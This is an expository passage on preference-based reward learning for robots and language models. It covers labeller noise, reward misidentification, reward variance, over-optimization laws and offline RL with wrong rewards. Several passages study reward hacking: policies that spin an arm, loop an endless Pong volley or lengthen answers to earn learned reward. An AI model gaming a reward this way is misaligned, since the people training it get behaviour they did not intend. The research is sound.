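Suppose each segment is one step long, and the agent chooses between a safe action that earns 4 points and a gamble that earns 10 or nothing with equal probability. The gamble is better because it averages 5 points. If a win were worth 6, the gamble would average only 3, and the safe action would be better. A noiseless teacher gives the same labels in both cases, because a win earns more than the safe action and a loss earns less. Two scripted teachers with these different rewards could therefore agree on every pair even though their optimal policies differ.

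Noise in the labels can help because it reveals how much better one result is than another. A labeller who follows Bradley-Terry probabilities chooses a win of 10 over the safe result more often than they choose a win of 6 over it, and with enough labels the reward model can learn this difference.

### Changing how people judge

If people and algorithms use different rules, one remedy is to teach people the rule the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with the delivery game. They showed some participants each segment's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for others. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to elicit partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" regret. Control groups labelled without this help.

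| Method | Intended rule | Labels closer to the rule | Better learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | partial return | yes | yes |
| Showing the numbers | regret | yes | yes |
| Training | partial return | yes | no |
| Training | regret | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | partial return | yes | yes |
| Training, then a new game | regret | no | yes |
| Changing the question | partial return | slightly | yes |
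| Changing the question | regret | not clearly | yes |

Training people to use partial return made them follow the scripted teacher's rule more closely, but the reward learned from their labels led to good policies less often than the reward learned from the control group's labels. The study's explanation is that a reward is difficult to recover from partial-return labels. If so, making people's labels match a scripted teacher's more often can make the learned reward worse.

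Training for regret did not carry over to labels in the new game, perhaps because the calculation tired people out. People trained for regret also had less room to improve, since untrained people were already closer to the regret rule than trained people were to the partial-return rule.

These results are tentative. The groups who saw the numbers had about 40 people each, but every other group had nine or ten. The researchers also judged the learned rewards by comparing curves, without a statistical test. The questions had an even weaker effect in a version of the game that involved chance. One question, meant to make people consider where the vehicle ended up, significantly moved their labels towards regret instead.

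### What labellers expect of the agent

The regret model assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces this assumption with whatever the labeller expects the agent to do. For example, a short road along a cliff is the better choice for an excellent driver, but a poor driver should take the long way round. Two people who both want a fast and safe journey could label the two routes differently because they have different opinions of the driver.

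The researchers tested the effect on policies in a small grid with a cliff. Their agent acted at random on a fixed share of steps, and training could not change this. A simulated labeller assumed a value for this share, correctly or incorrectly, when comparing recorded attempts. The table shows the average return.

| Labeller's assumption | Agent never random | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
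|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Three of the four agents learned the best policy when the labeller correctly assumed how reliable they were. Underestimating the perfectly reliable agent reduced its return by more than half. For two of the unreliable agents, a correct assumption beat the assumption of perfect control by only 0.4 and 1.1 points. The third, which acted at random 10% of the time, did better when the labeller assumed perfect control.

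Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's labels depend on such beliefs by showing some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it crashing. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster in one and more cautiously in the other. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and balanced the groups, which left 46 people in each. They analysed only answers given with very high confidence.

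People who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If one person is picked at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from a third group that had seen no video.

A scripted teacher's labels depend only on the two segments, so showing people a video beforehand could change how often their labels match the teacher's without changing what they want. In online training, labellers watch the policy improve, which may shift their expectations in the same way. This could explain some of the change in matching rates between early and late rounds, although the walking-robot experiment did not measure this effect.

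### Telling noise from differences between people

Pooling many people's labels reduces random mistakes, but it also blends preferences that really differ. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by sorting people into a few groups and training a reward model and a policy for each group. People label single segments as good or bad instead of comparing pairs.

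The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their labels. Suppose one model gives each of a person's ten labels a probability of 70% and another gives each of them 50%. If both groups were equally likely beforehand, there is a 97% probability that the person belongs to the first. Ten noisy labels can therefore be enough to choose between two existing reward models, though they are far too few to train one. The algorithm then retrains each group's model, mostly on its own members' labels, and repeats the assignment.

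Before it uses any labels, the method trains part of the reward model to predict how each action changes the robot's state. The walking-robot experiment used REED for a similar purpose. Wrong labels can't distort this part of the model, so they can do less harm.

Kim and colleagues tested the method offline on four simulated robots and added varying amounts of noise to the labels. They report that, across these noise levels, the method served users better overall than either one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user. This suggests that some of the harm from noisy labels depends on the reward model and can be reduced without better labellers. The test compares learning methods, so it doesn't show how much a given flip rate lowers performance.

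### Accurate predictions for the wrong reason

A reward model can learn the wrong reward even from correct labels. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 pairs labelled by an exact scripted teacher. In the three tasks, a robot had to reach a target with its arm, feed a patient, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

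| Task | Held-out pairs ranked correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policy trained to reach a target folded its arm and spun. In the labelled data, fast joint movements correlated weakly with high reward, and the reward model had learned to reward speed. It scored the spinning policy 45 and a policy that reached the target properly 3, so the reinforcement learning had worked as intended and the problem was in the learned reward.

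In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in almost every recorded attempt. Moving the spoon further in that direction therefore predicted the labels nearly as well as bringing it closer to the mouth did. The trained robot carried the spoon towards the patient's head and sometimes behind it.

Tien and colleagues collected all the labels before training the policies, so no labeller compared a spinning arm with one that reached its target. Even if two labellers agreed on every recorded pair, their labels would not correct this mistake.

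The reward model's inputs also matter. Removing irrelevant ones, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. In the feeding task, removing the food's position from the reward model's inputs reduced success from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the task reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food's position as an input. People often judge by things that a robot's sensors do not record, and a reward model has to fit those judgements using the inputs it has.

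Noisy labels made the problem worse when Tien and colleagues repeated the experiment with simulated errors like those Lee and colleagues used, including a flip rate of 0.1. The policies did much worse, although the reward models still ranked held-out pairs accurately. For two of the error types, the reward models were at least as accurate as the one trained on exact labels. The $(1-2e)^2$ formula can't predict this outcome because it treats noise as a loss of labels.

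A separate measure of the distance between reward functions helps to explain this result. The rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the task reward than those learned from exact labels on the behaviour in the labelled data, but further from it on the behaviour that the policies later produced.

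## How an inaccurate reward affects the trained policy

In the reaching task, a policy trained with a reward model that ranked nearly all held-out pairs correctly usually failed. Conversely, a reward model that gets half of all pairs wrong can produce an excellent policy. Accuracy counts every pair equally, but the policy depends mainly on which behaviours earn the most predicted reward and how quickly training can find them.

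### Errors at the top and errors lower down

Suppose a robot has only four possible behaviours, A, B, C and D, with true rewards of 10, 3, 2 and 1. These behaviours form six pairs. One reward model ranks A first but reverses the order of the other three. Another swaps only A and B.

| Reward model | Its ranking | Pairs ranked correctly | What the policy learns | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
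| Reverses the lower three | A, D, C, B | 3 of 6 (50%) | A, worth 10 | 0 |
| Swaps the top two | B, A, C, D | 5 of 6 (83%) | B, worth 3 | 7 |

The gap-weighted matching rate, which weights each pair by its gap in value, ranks the two models correctly. The model that reverses the lower three then scores 86%, because its mistakes involve gaps of only 1 or 2, and the model that swaps the top two scores 75%.

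The same arithmetic applies to labels. Suppose a scripted teacher ranks four behaviours A, B, C, D, from best to worst. A person who ranks them A, D, C, B agrees with the teacher on half the pairs, which is no better than chance, but both would train the robot to do A, so strong agreement isn't necessary in this case. A person who ranks them B, A, C, D agrees with the teacher on 83% of pairs but would train the robot to do B, which is much worse by the teacher's standard.

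If A is too hard for the robot to learn, the reward model that swaps the top two behaviours becomes the better of the two models. It leads the robot to B, the best behaviour still available, while the model that reverses the lower three leads it to D, which is worth 1.

### Changes that leave the best policy unchanged

Some changes to a reward never affect which policy is best. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number scales the differences between policies but does not change their ranking.

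Adding the same constant to the reward at every step doesn't change how policies rank if all episodes have the same length, since every policy's total shifts by the same amount. If episodes can end early, a constant can reverse the ranking. Suppose a hopping robot earns 1 point per step, so staying up for 1,000 steps earns 1,000 points and falling after 100 steps earns 100. Subtracting 2 from every step's reward turns these totals into −1,000 and −100, and the best policy is now to fall as soon as possible.

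When two segments have the same length, preference labels can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step, because the constant cancels out in the Bradley-Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues shifted their learned rewards to an average of zero for this reason. They also stopped robot episodes from ending when the robot fell, and replaced the early ending with a penalty that the robot had to learn. They did this because an early ending reveals something about the task, but fixed episode lengths also make the constant harmless, since it adds the same total to every episode.

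Potential-based shaping is a less obvious change. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds the change in potential to the reward:

$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards and equals 1 if there is no discounting. Over an episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel. If every episode ends in a state with zero potential, the only term left depends on the starting state, which the policy does not control.

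Shaping a reward can reverse a label without changing the best policy, as labels based on regret show. In the delivery game, let the potential of a state be the most reward the vehicle can still collect from there. The shaped total of a segment is then the negative of its regret, which is −2 for the segment that moves away from the goal and 0 for the one that moves towards it. This reverses the label that the unshaped reward gives the pair.

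A potential-based reward adds reward when the agent enters a good position and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles. Rewarding every hit in Pong doesn't have this form, because the agent gets the bonus again each time it returns the ball.

These guarantees all concern the best possible policy, which training may reach slowly or never. On robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues trained slightly better policies with 1,400 scripted labels than with the task reward itself. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it also gave credit to behaviour that usually comes just before high reward.

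### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* why a reward that ranks answers perfectly can still train a language model badly. They analyze policy gradient methods, the usual way to train language models with reinforcement learning. These methods sample answers from the current policy, compare each answer's reward with the average, and make the above-average answers more likely.

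Suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a bad answer the other half. With rewards of 1 for the good answer and 0 for the bad one, the average is 0.5 and the good answer is 0.5 above it. With rewards of 0.51 and 0.49, the good answer is only 0.01 above the average. Both sets of rewards rank the pair correctly, but the push towards the good answer is 50 times weaker in the second case.

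The relevant quantity is the reward variance under the current policy $\pi$. If $y$ and $y'$ are two answers sampled from the policy for the same prompt,

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}[r] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))^2\big].$$

Answers that a policy almost never gives barely affect the variance of its rewards. A reward model can therefore score good answers far above bad ones on a benchmark and still have a low variance for a particular policy, because it gives nearly the same reward to everything that policy is likely to write.

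Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer, other things being equal. This lower limit applies to progress on both the true reward and the learned one. The proof shows that low variance makes the slope of the training objective small, and that the slope can't steepen quickly during training.

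Two further results follow for a simplified policy that stores a separate adjustable number for every possible answer:

- For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes progress on the true reward as slow as one likes, and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. The accurate model keeps the right order but squeezes the rewards of all likely answers together. The inaccurate one gives a single good answer a much higher reward than everything else and gets most of the other pairs wrong.
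- The best reward model depends on the starting policy. Suppose there are two good answers, and each of two reward models gives a high reward to only one of them. A policy that already gives the first answer fairly often learns quickly from the model that rewards it, but learns hardly anything from the other.

These results don't mean that accuracy slows learning. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

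To test the theory, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with seven rewards. They used ArmoRM, a large public reward model, as the true reward. Five of the seven were reward models trained on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a standard dataset. The researchers made another by squeezing the true reward's values closer together without changing their order.

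| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from 100% own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from 75% own answers | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned from 50% own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from 25% own answers | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned from dataset answers only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
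| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a learned reward raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

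The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general finding, because it comes from only a few reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. They note that accuracy can correlate positively with improvement in other sets of reward models.

High variance alone isn't enough either. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models. Training with the highest-variance reward model increased that model's reward the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the true reward to rise with it. Which of the four worked best depended on the language model, as the theory predicts.

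Two label sources can therefore lead to reward models that are equally accurate but train policies at very different speeds. A larger spread in rewards can also compensate for a reward model's lower accuracy when training is short. The first-round scores in the walking-robot experiment came after very short training, so they may partly reflect how quickly each reward model got the robot moving.

### Errors that speed up learning

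Reward errors can also help a policy avoid getting stuck. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that can give an excellent answer, a mediocre one or a bad one, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. In their simplest setting, the score that determines an answer's probability grows at a rate of

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A common answer therefore gains faster than a rare one that is equally good.

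Suppose the policy starts out giving the excellent answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 30% and bad ones 69%. Its average reward is −0.44. The excellent answer's score grows at 0.01 × 1.44, or about 0.014, while the mediocre answer's score grows at 0.30 × 1.24, or about 0.37. Because the mediocre answer's score grows 26 times as fast, the policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time. The reward variance is then close to zero, and further progress is very slow.

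Now suppose the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1. The average falls to −0.98, the excellent answer's score grows at about 0.020, and the mediocre answer's score shrinks. The policy then shifts toward the excellent answer without first favoring the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time this saves can be arbitrarily large if the excellent answer is rare enough at the start.

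They also identify errors that make little difference. A wrong reward for an answer that the policy rarely gives has almost no effect at first, because the answer's low probability limits its influence. It also usually doesn't matter whether the reward model scores a bad answer slightly or far below average, since the policy moves away from it in both cases. By contrast, a moderately high reward for a common bad answer can hold training back even if the best answer still has the highest reward.

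The proofs assume a single prompt and a simple kind of policy, so the researchers also ran an experiment with a language model, Qwen3-1.7B. Each answer had to meet two formatting requirements. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave a point only if the answer met both. When one requirement was much easier than the other for the initial model, half points could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while it learned both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, either reward usually worked.

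Credit for partial success also helped people teach an agent to play Enduro. In experiments by Shang and colleagues, training with half credit for partial success sometimes worked where training with the stricter reward failed. Whether a labeller should prefer a half-finished attempt thus depends on what the policy can already do, and a scripted teacher that compares task rewards does not account for this.

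### How well accuracy predicts the policy

Two studies from 2024 raised the question that Razin and colleagues tried to answer. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer factual questions, using reward models taken from different stages of their own training. Reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies. Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting by the most accurate reward models.

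The evidence for a paradox is weak. The reward models ranged in accuracy from 64% to 77% on factuality, 49% to 69% on relevance and 44% to 70% on completeness. The researchers scored the trained policies with three other reward models, which were 78%, 70% and 71% accurate. These were only about one percentage point more accurate than the most accurate reward models tested, so a policy could score well by giving answers that the scoring models wrongly rated highly. Reward variance might explain part of the result, since the reward model that produced the best policy for relevance gave more varied rewards than the most accurate one. But for factuality, the reward model that produced the best policy gave less varied rewards.

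In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied how disagreement in the labels affects the policy. They trained ten reward models from the same language model on the same pairs, but reversed a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations.

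They then improved a policy with PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm, and separately with best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, without further training. More accurate reward models generally led to better results, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Yet some reward models of similar accuracy led to quite different policies. The 90 combinations also share only ten reward models, so they provide less evidence than 90 independent combinations would.

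How well accuracy predicted the policy's performance depended on which pairs Wen and colleagues used to measure it. For PPO, accuracy was most predictive when the test compared top-ranked answers with middling ones. For best-of-n, it was more predictive when the test compared middling answers with poor ones. They think this is because PPO changes the policy more, so its results depend more on how the reward model ranks very good answers. Misranking those answers is the same kind of error as swapping A and B in the four-behaviour example.

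Later studies covered more varied reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

| Study | Reward models compared | Correlation of accuracy with best-of-n results | Relation to results of reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | 0.75 | correlation of 0.61 |
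| Malik and colleagues | 113 for best-of-n, 17 for PPO | 0.87 | rough guide at the low end, then a plateau |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 on each of 4 language models | not tested | correlation below 0.4, sometimes negative |

Best-of-n is easier to predict for two reasons. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best one, however close its rewards are. And the language model doesn't change, so its answers stay similar to the ones on which the reward model was tested.

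In the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues, reward models with benchmark accuracy scores between 49.8 and 68.5 produced similarly good policies. This is some of the best evidence that a moderate loss of accuracy can be harmless, although it may also mean that the language model being trained had little left to gain from PPO on the tasks tested.

Policies trained with other high-scoring reward models performed well below the plateau. Performance dropped when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, meaning different starting versions of a language model, and when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts than those used for PPO. Changing the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point did not remove the gap between lineages. Malik and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward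 model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

Shang and colleagues tried to make accuracy a better predictor of policy performance. Their version doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if the reward model scores all the worse answers below the policy's average, since training would move the policy away from those answers anyway. This usually predicted performance better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation never reached 0.4. The true reward in these tests was again a reward model, but using a GPT model as the judge instead gave similar results.

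Reward models with similar benchmark scores can produce policies of very different quality. *R-Align* (2026) tested two language models as reward models that scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. With one of them, the policy's performance collapsed during training, even though its reward kept rising. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and found that the largest produced the best chat policy. Policy quality broadly followed benchmark scores, but a higher score did not always mean a better policy. The policy trained with the smallest reward model tended to increase its reward by writing longer answers.

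### How optimization magnifies errors

A reward model can rank almost every pair correctly and still produce a very bad policy. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, and a reward model ranks all of them correctly except the worst, which it puts first. It is wrong on only 999 of 499,500 pairs, so its accuracy is 99.8%, but a policy that fully maximises this reward would choose the worst behaviour.

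Wen and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fluri and colleagues whose subtitle states that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best one. Training error is averaged over the behaviour in the training data, but the policy can move to behaviour that is rare in that data. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) reports evidence that pessimistic evaluations of reward models, which focus on their failures, predict policy performance better than average scores do.

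The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as the true reward, had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels. As the policy earned more of the learned reward, the true reward first rose and then fell, a decline called over-optimization.

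They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by its KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, the true reward gained through best-of-n selection closely follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

and for reinforcement learning it follows $d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, $d^2$ equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the true reward gained peaks at 0.83 when the reward model picks from about 43 answers. It falls to 0.66 with 1,000 answers and 0.16 with 60,000.

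Whether two reward models appear equally good can therefore depend on when training stops. Short training favours a reward with a large spread, as Razin and colleagues found, but longer training exposes its errors. In their experiments, some policies trained on learned rewards were at first ahead of those trained on the true reward, but they levelled off sooner, and their true reward could start to fall.

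Purely random errors can't cause such a decline. Suppose the learned reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Let $f$ be the share of the variance in the learned reward that comes from the true reward. On average, $f$ is also the share of any gain in learned reward that is real. Working through the formulas of Wen and colleagues gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{f}}{\pi}.$$

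| Accuracy | Share of the gain that is real |
|---|---|
| 65% | 21% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 95% | 98% |

A policy trained on the 65% model makes disappointing progress, but its performance never declines as it earns more of the learned reward. Gao and colleagues observed a decline, so they conclude that the errors must have had a different form. At similar levels of accuracy, Wen and colleagues found almost no decline when one of their reward models served as the true reward and a clear decline when another did, so accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a reward model makes.

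Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more labels led to higher true reward and less over-optimization. They also found weak evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to over-optimization, whether that loss came from more data or a larger model. A held-out test may therefore be a reasonable way to compare reward models within one family, but it is less reliable across families.

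Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much the number of labels limits the gain. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two terms limits the gain. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, moving the policy further from its starting point stops improving it and risks over-optimization. When the number of comparisons is the limit, increasing it from 1,000 to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results.

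The same law holds when labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, though noise can lower the gain by a constant factor. This gives a rough estimate of how random label errors affect the policy. At a flip rate of 0.1, 100,000 labels are about as useful as 64,000 clean ones, and the law predicts a gain only 2% smaller than 100,000 clean labels would give. Nobody has tested this estimate, which combines two approximations, but it fits the finding that human-like error rates did little harm in most Atari games. It doesn't apply to labels that consistently favour something other than the intended goal.

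Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on preference labels. The models' win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning.

### How fresh queries correct the reward

Collecting labels during training limits the harm from an inaccurate reward, because the labeller sees what the policy has learned to do. In the example with 1,000 behaviours, a random pair has a 0.2% chance of including the overrated one, so 700 labels on random pairs would include it only once or twice. Once the policy starts to favour that behaviour, it appears in many of the new pairs. Each label against it also has a large effect, because it contradicts a confident prediction.

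Christiano and colleagues tested the value of fresh queries during training by collecting all the labels at the beginning instead. They used 700 scripted labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and the policies performed poorly. In Pong, some agents learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and they repeated the same volley indefinitely. The labels came from an exact scripted teacher, so labelling mistakes can't explain the failure. The early clips didn't show enough of the game, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

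In the normal version of the method, labelling continued throughout training, but its rate roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. This gave the reward model a reasonable start and left some labels for behaviour that appeared later. In the walking-robot experiment, by contrast, labelling stopped well before training ended.

New queries are less effective at correcting the reward model when it underrates a behaviour. If it ranks B above A and the policy settles on B, new pairs will mostly show B twice, so the labeller will rarely get the chance to prefer A. The policy has to keep trying other behaviours for the labeller to reveal the mistake. In their robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues adjusted a setting that encourages varied behaviour, because an algorithm can stop exploring too early when the reward keeps changing.

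New queries do not resolve a consistent disagreement about the goal. In Pong, a scripted teacher that compares points would soon rate an endless volley below a clip in which the agent scores, but a person who values every successful hit would keep approving the volley.

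## Why training on a fixed dataset can hide bad labels

Bad labels often do less damage in offline training than online, even though offline training has no new queries to correct a mistaken reward. Many offline algorithms keep the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset, so if that behaviour is good, the policy can be good even when the reward is meaningless.

### How offline algorithms stay within the data

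An offline algorithm has to estimate the value of actions it cannot try. If it overrates an action missing from the dataset, the policy will choose that action, and no new experience will reveal the mistake. Most offline algorithms therefore use pessimism, which means treating unfamiliar actions as bad. Some penalise the policy for departing from the recorded actions, while CQL lowers the estimated value of actions missing from the data. ATAC, roughly speaking, judges a policy by the lowest estimate of its value that still fits the data.

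Behaviour cloning ignores rewards and copies the recorded actions. A pessimistic algorithm also accounts for what follows an action, and avoids even a recorded action if it leads to a situation the data don't cover. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) named this tendency in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and showed that it can produce good policies even without a correct reward.

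### Long successes and short failures

Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and a dataset contains two recordings of a walking robot. In one, the robot walks carefully for all 100 steps. In the other, it lurches forward and falls after 20 steps, which ends the recording. The true reward is 1 point per step. The dataset doesn't show what happens after the fall, so a pessimistic learner subtracts 2 points for each of the 80 missing steps.

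| Reward per recorded step | Careful walk | Fall after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, 1 | 100 | 20 − 160 = −140 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 − 160 = −160 |
| Random, 0.5 on average | 50 | 10 − 160 = −150 |
| Negated, −1 | −100 | −20 − 160 = −180 |

The learner copies the careful walk in every case. If a labeller got every comparison backwards, the learned reward would resemble the negated one, and the robot would still walk. With the negated reward, however, the careful walk outscores falling only if the penalty for each missing step is more than 1 point. With no penalty, falling would score −20 and the careful walk −100, so the learner would choose to fall.

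The labels matter once the dataset includes a third recording, in which the robot stands still for 100 steps and earns 0.2 points per step. Pessimism still rules out falling, but the choice between walking and standing depends on the reward. Walking scores 100 and standing scores 20 under the true reward, but negating the reward changes these totals to −100 and −20, which makes standing the better option.

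### Policies trained on wrong rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies, including trial runs, with five offline algorithms. For the main tests, they replaced the task reward in each dataset with zero, a random number between 0 and 1 at every step, or its own negative. They then scored the policies by the real task reward and averaged the scores over ten runs. The table gives ATAC's results on some of the D4RL data, where a score of 100 is roughly expert level. The half-cheetah is a running robot whose episodes always last 1,000 steps.

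| Robot and source of the data | Average in the data | Task reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker, mediocre policy | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Half-cheetah, expert policy | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, many policies | 14.8 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
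| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

In the first row, all three wrong rewards led to better policies than the task reward. Copying alone can't explain this, because behaviour cloning scored only 53. Recordings of the hopper end when it falls, so the longest ones have the highest scores, as in the worked example. The hopper stayed up for an average of 457 steps in the recordings, 808 after training with the task reward, and nearly all 1,000 after training with the wrong rewards.

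The effect also appeared in Meta-World, a set of tasks for a robot arm. In the peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the task reward and 83% to 92% of the time with the wrong ones, compared with 58% for behaviour cloning. The researchers had ended successful recordings at the moment of success, which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever, while failures timed out after 500 steps. They note that the advantage would generally disappear in the original version of these tasks, where every recording has the same length.

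Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, using the true score in trial runs. Their results therefore show how well a policy can do with a wrong reward and well-chosen settings. Someone with only preference labels could not choose the settings this way.

### When a wrong reward is provably good enough

The proof treats a pessimistic algorithm as if it were solving a constrained problem, which is to maximise the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, while never leaving the situations and actions that the dataset contains. Three conditions then guarantee a nearly optimal policy:

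1. The dataset covers everything the best policy would do.
2. The algorithm is pessimistic enough.
3. The data have a positive bias. For every wrong reward under consideration, any policy that solves the constrained problem must lose at most a small amount $\epsilon$ of true return.

Write $V^*$ for the true return of the best policy and $\hat V$ for that of the learned one. The result is then

$$V^* - \hat V \le \epsilon + O(\iota),$$

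where the error $\iota$ shrinks as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic.

The proof relies mostly on the third condition, which nearly assumes the conclusion. The condition holds exactly if an optimal policy produced all the data, since a policy can then stay within the data only by behaving optimally. It also holds when longer recordings come from better behaviour. The proof can't show how many real datasets meet the condition, so finding out requires experiments.

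### Where the effect fails

Data from many different policies include many ways to stay upright, some of them poor. Hopper and walker policies trained on such data lost between 18 and 53 points when a wrong reward replaced the task reward. More varied data, usually considered an advantage, can therefore make a policy more sensitive to bad labels.

The half-cheetah data has no short, failed episodes for ATAC to avoid. ATAC scored close to the mediocre policy when it was trained on the mixed data with wrong rewards. Wrong rewards did no harm on the expert data, because every recording was worth copying.

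Li and colleagues also report that CQL nearly always failed with wrong rewards on the walker. On the data from a mediocre policy, its score fell from 81 to between 1 and 15. But they had also deleted the steps on which the robot fell, so that falling would count as leaving the data. When they deleted those steps and kept the task reward, CQL scored 2. The deletion alone could have caused the drop, so this result is weak evidence of how CQL responds to bad labels. The deletion affected ATAC much less.

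### Which benchmarks depend on the reward

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) ran a similar check before testing their preference method. They set every reward in a dataset to zero, or to the dataset's average, and trained policies with four algorithms.

Their main results use AWR, which copies recorded actions but gives each one a weight of

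$$e^{(R - V)/\beta},$$

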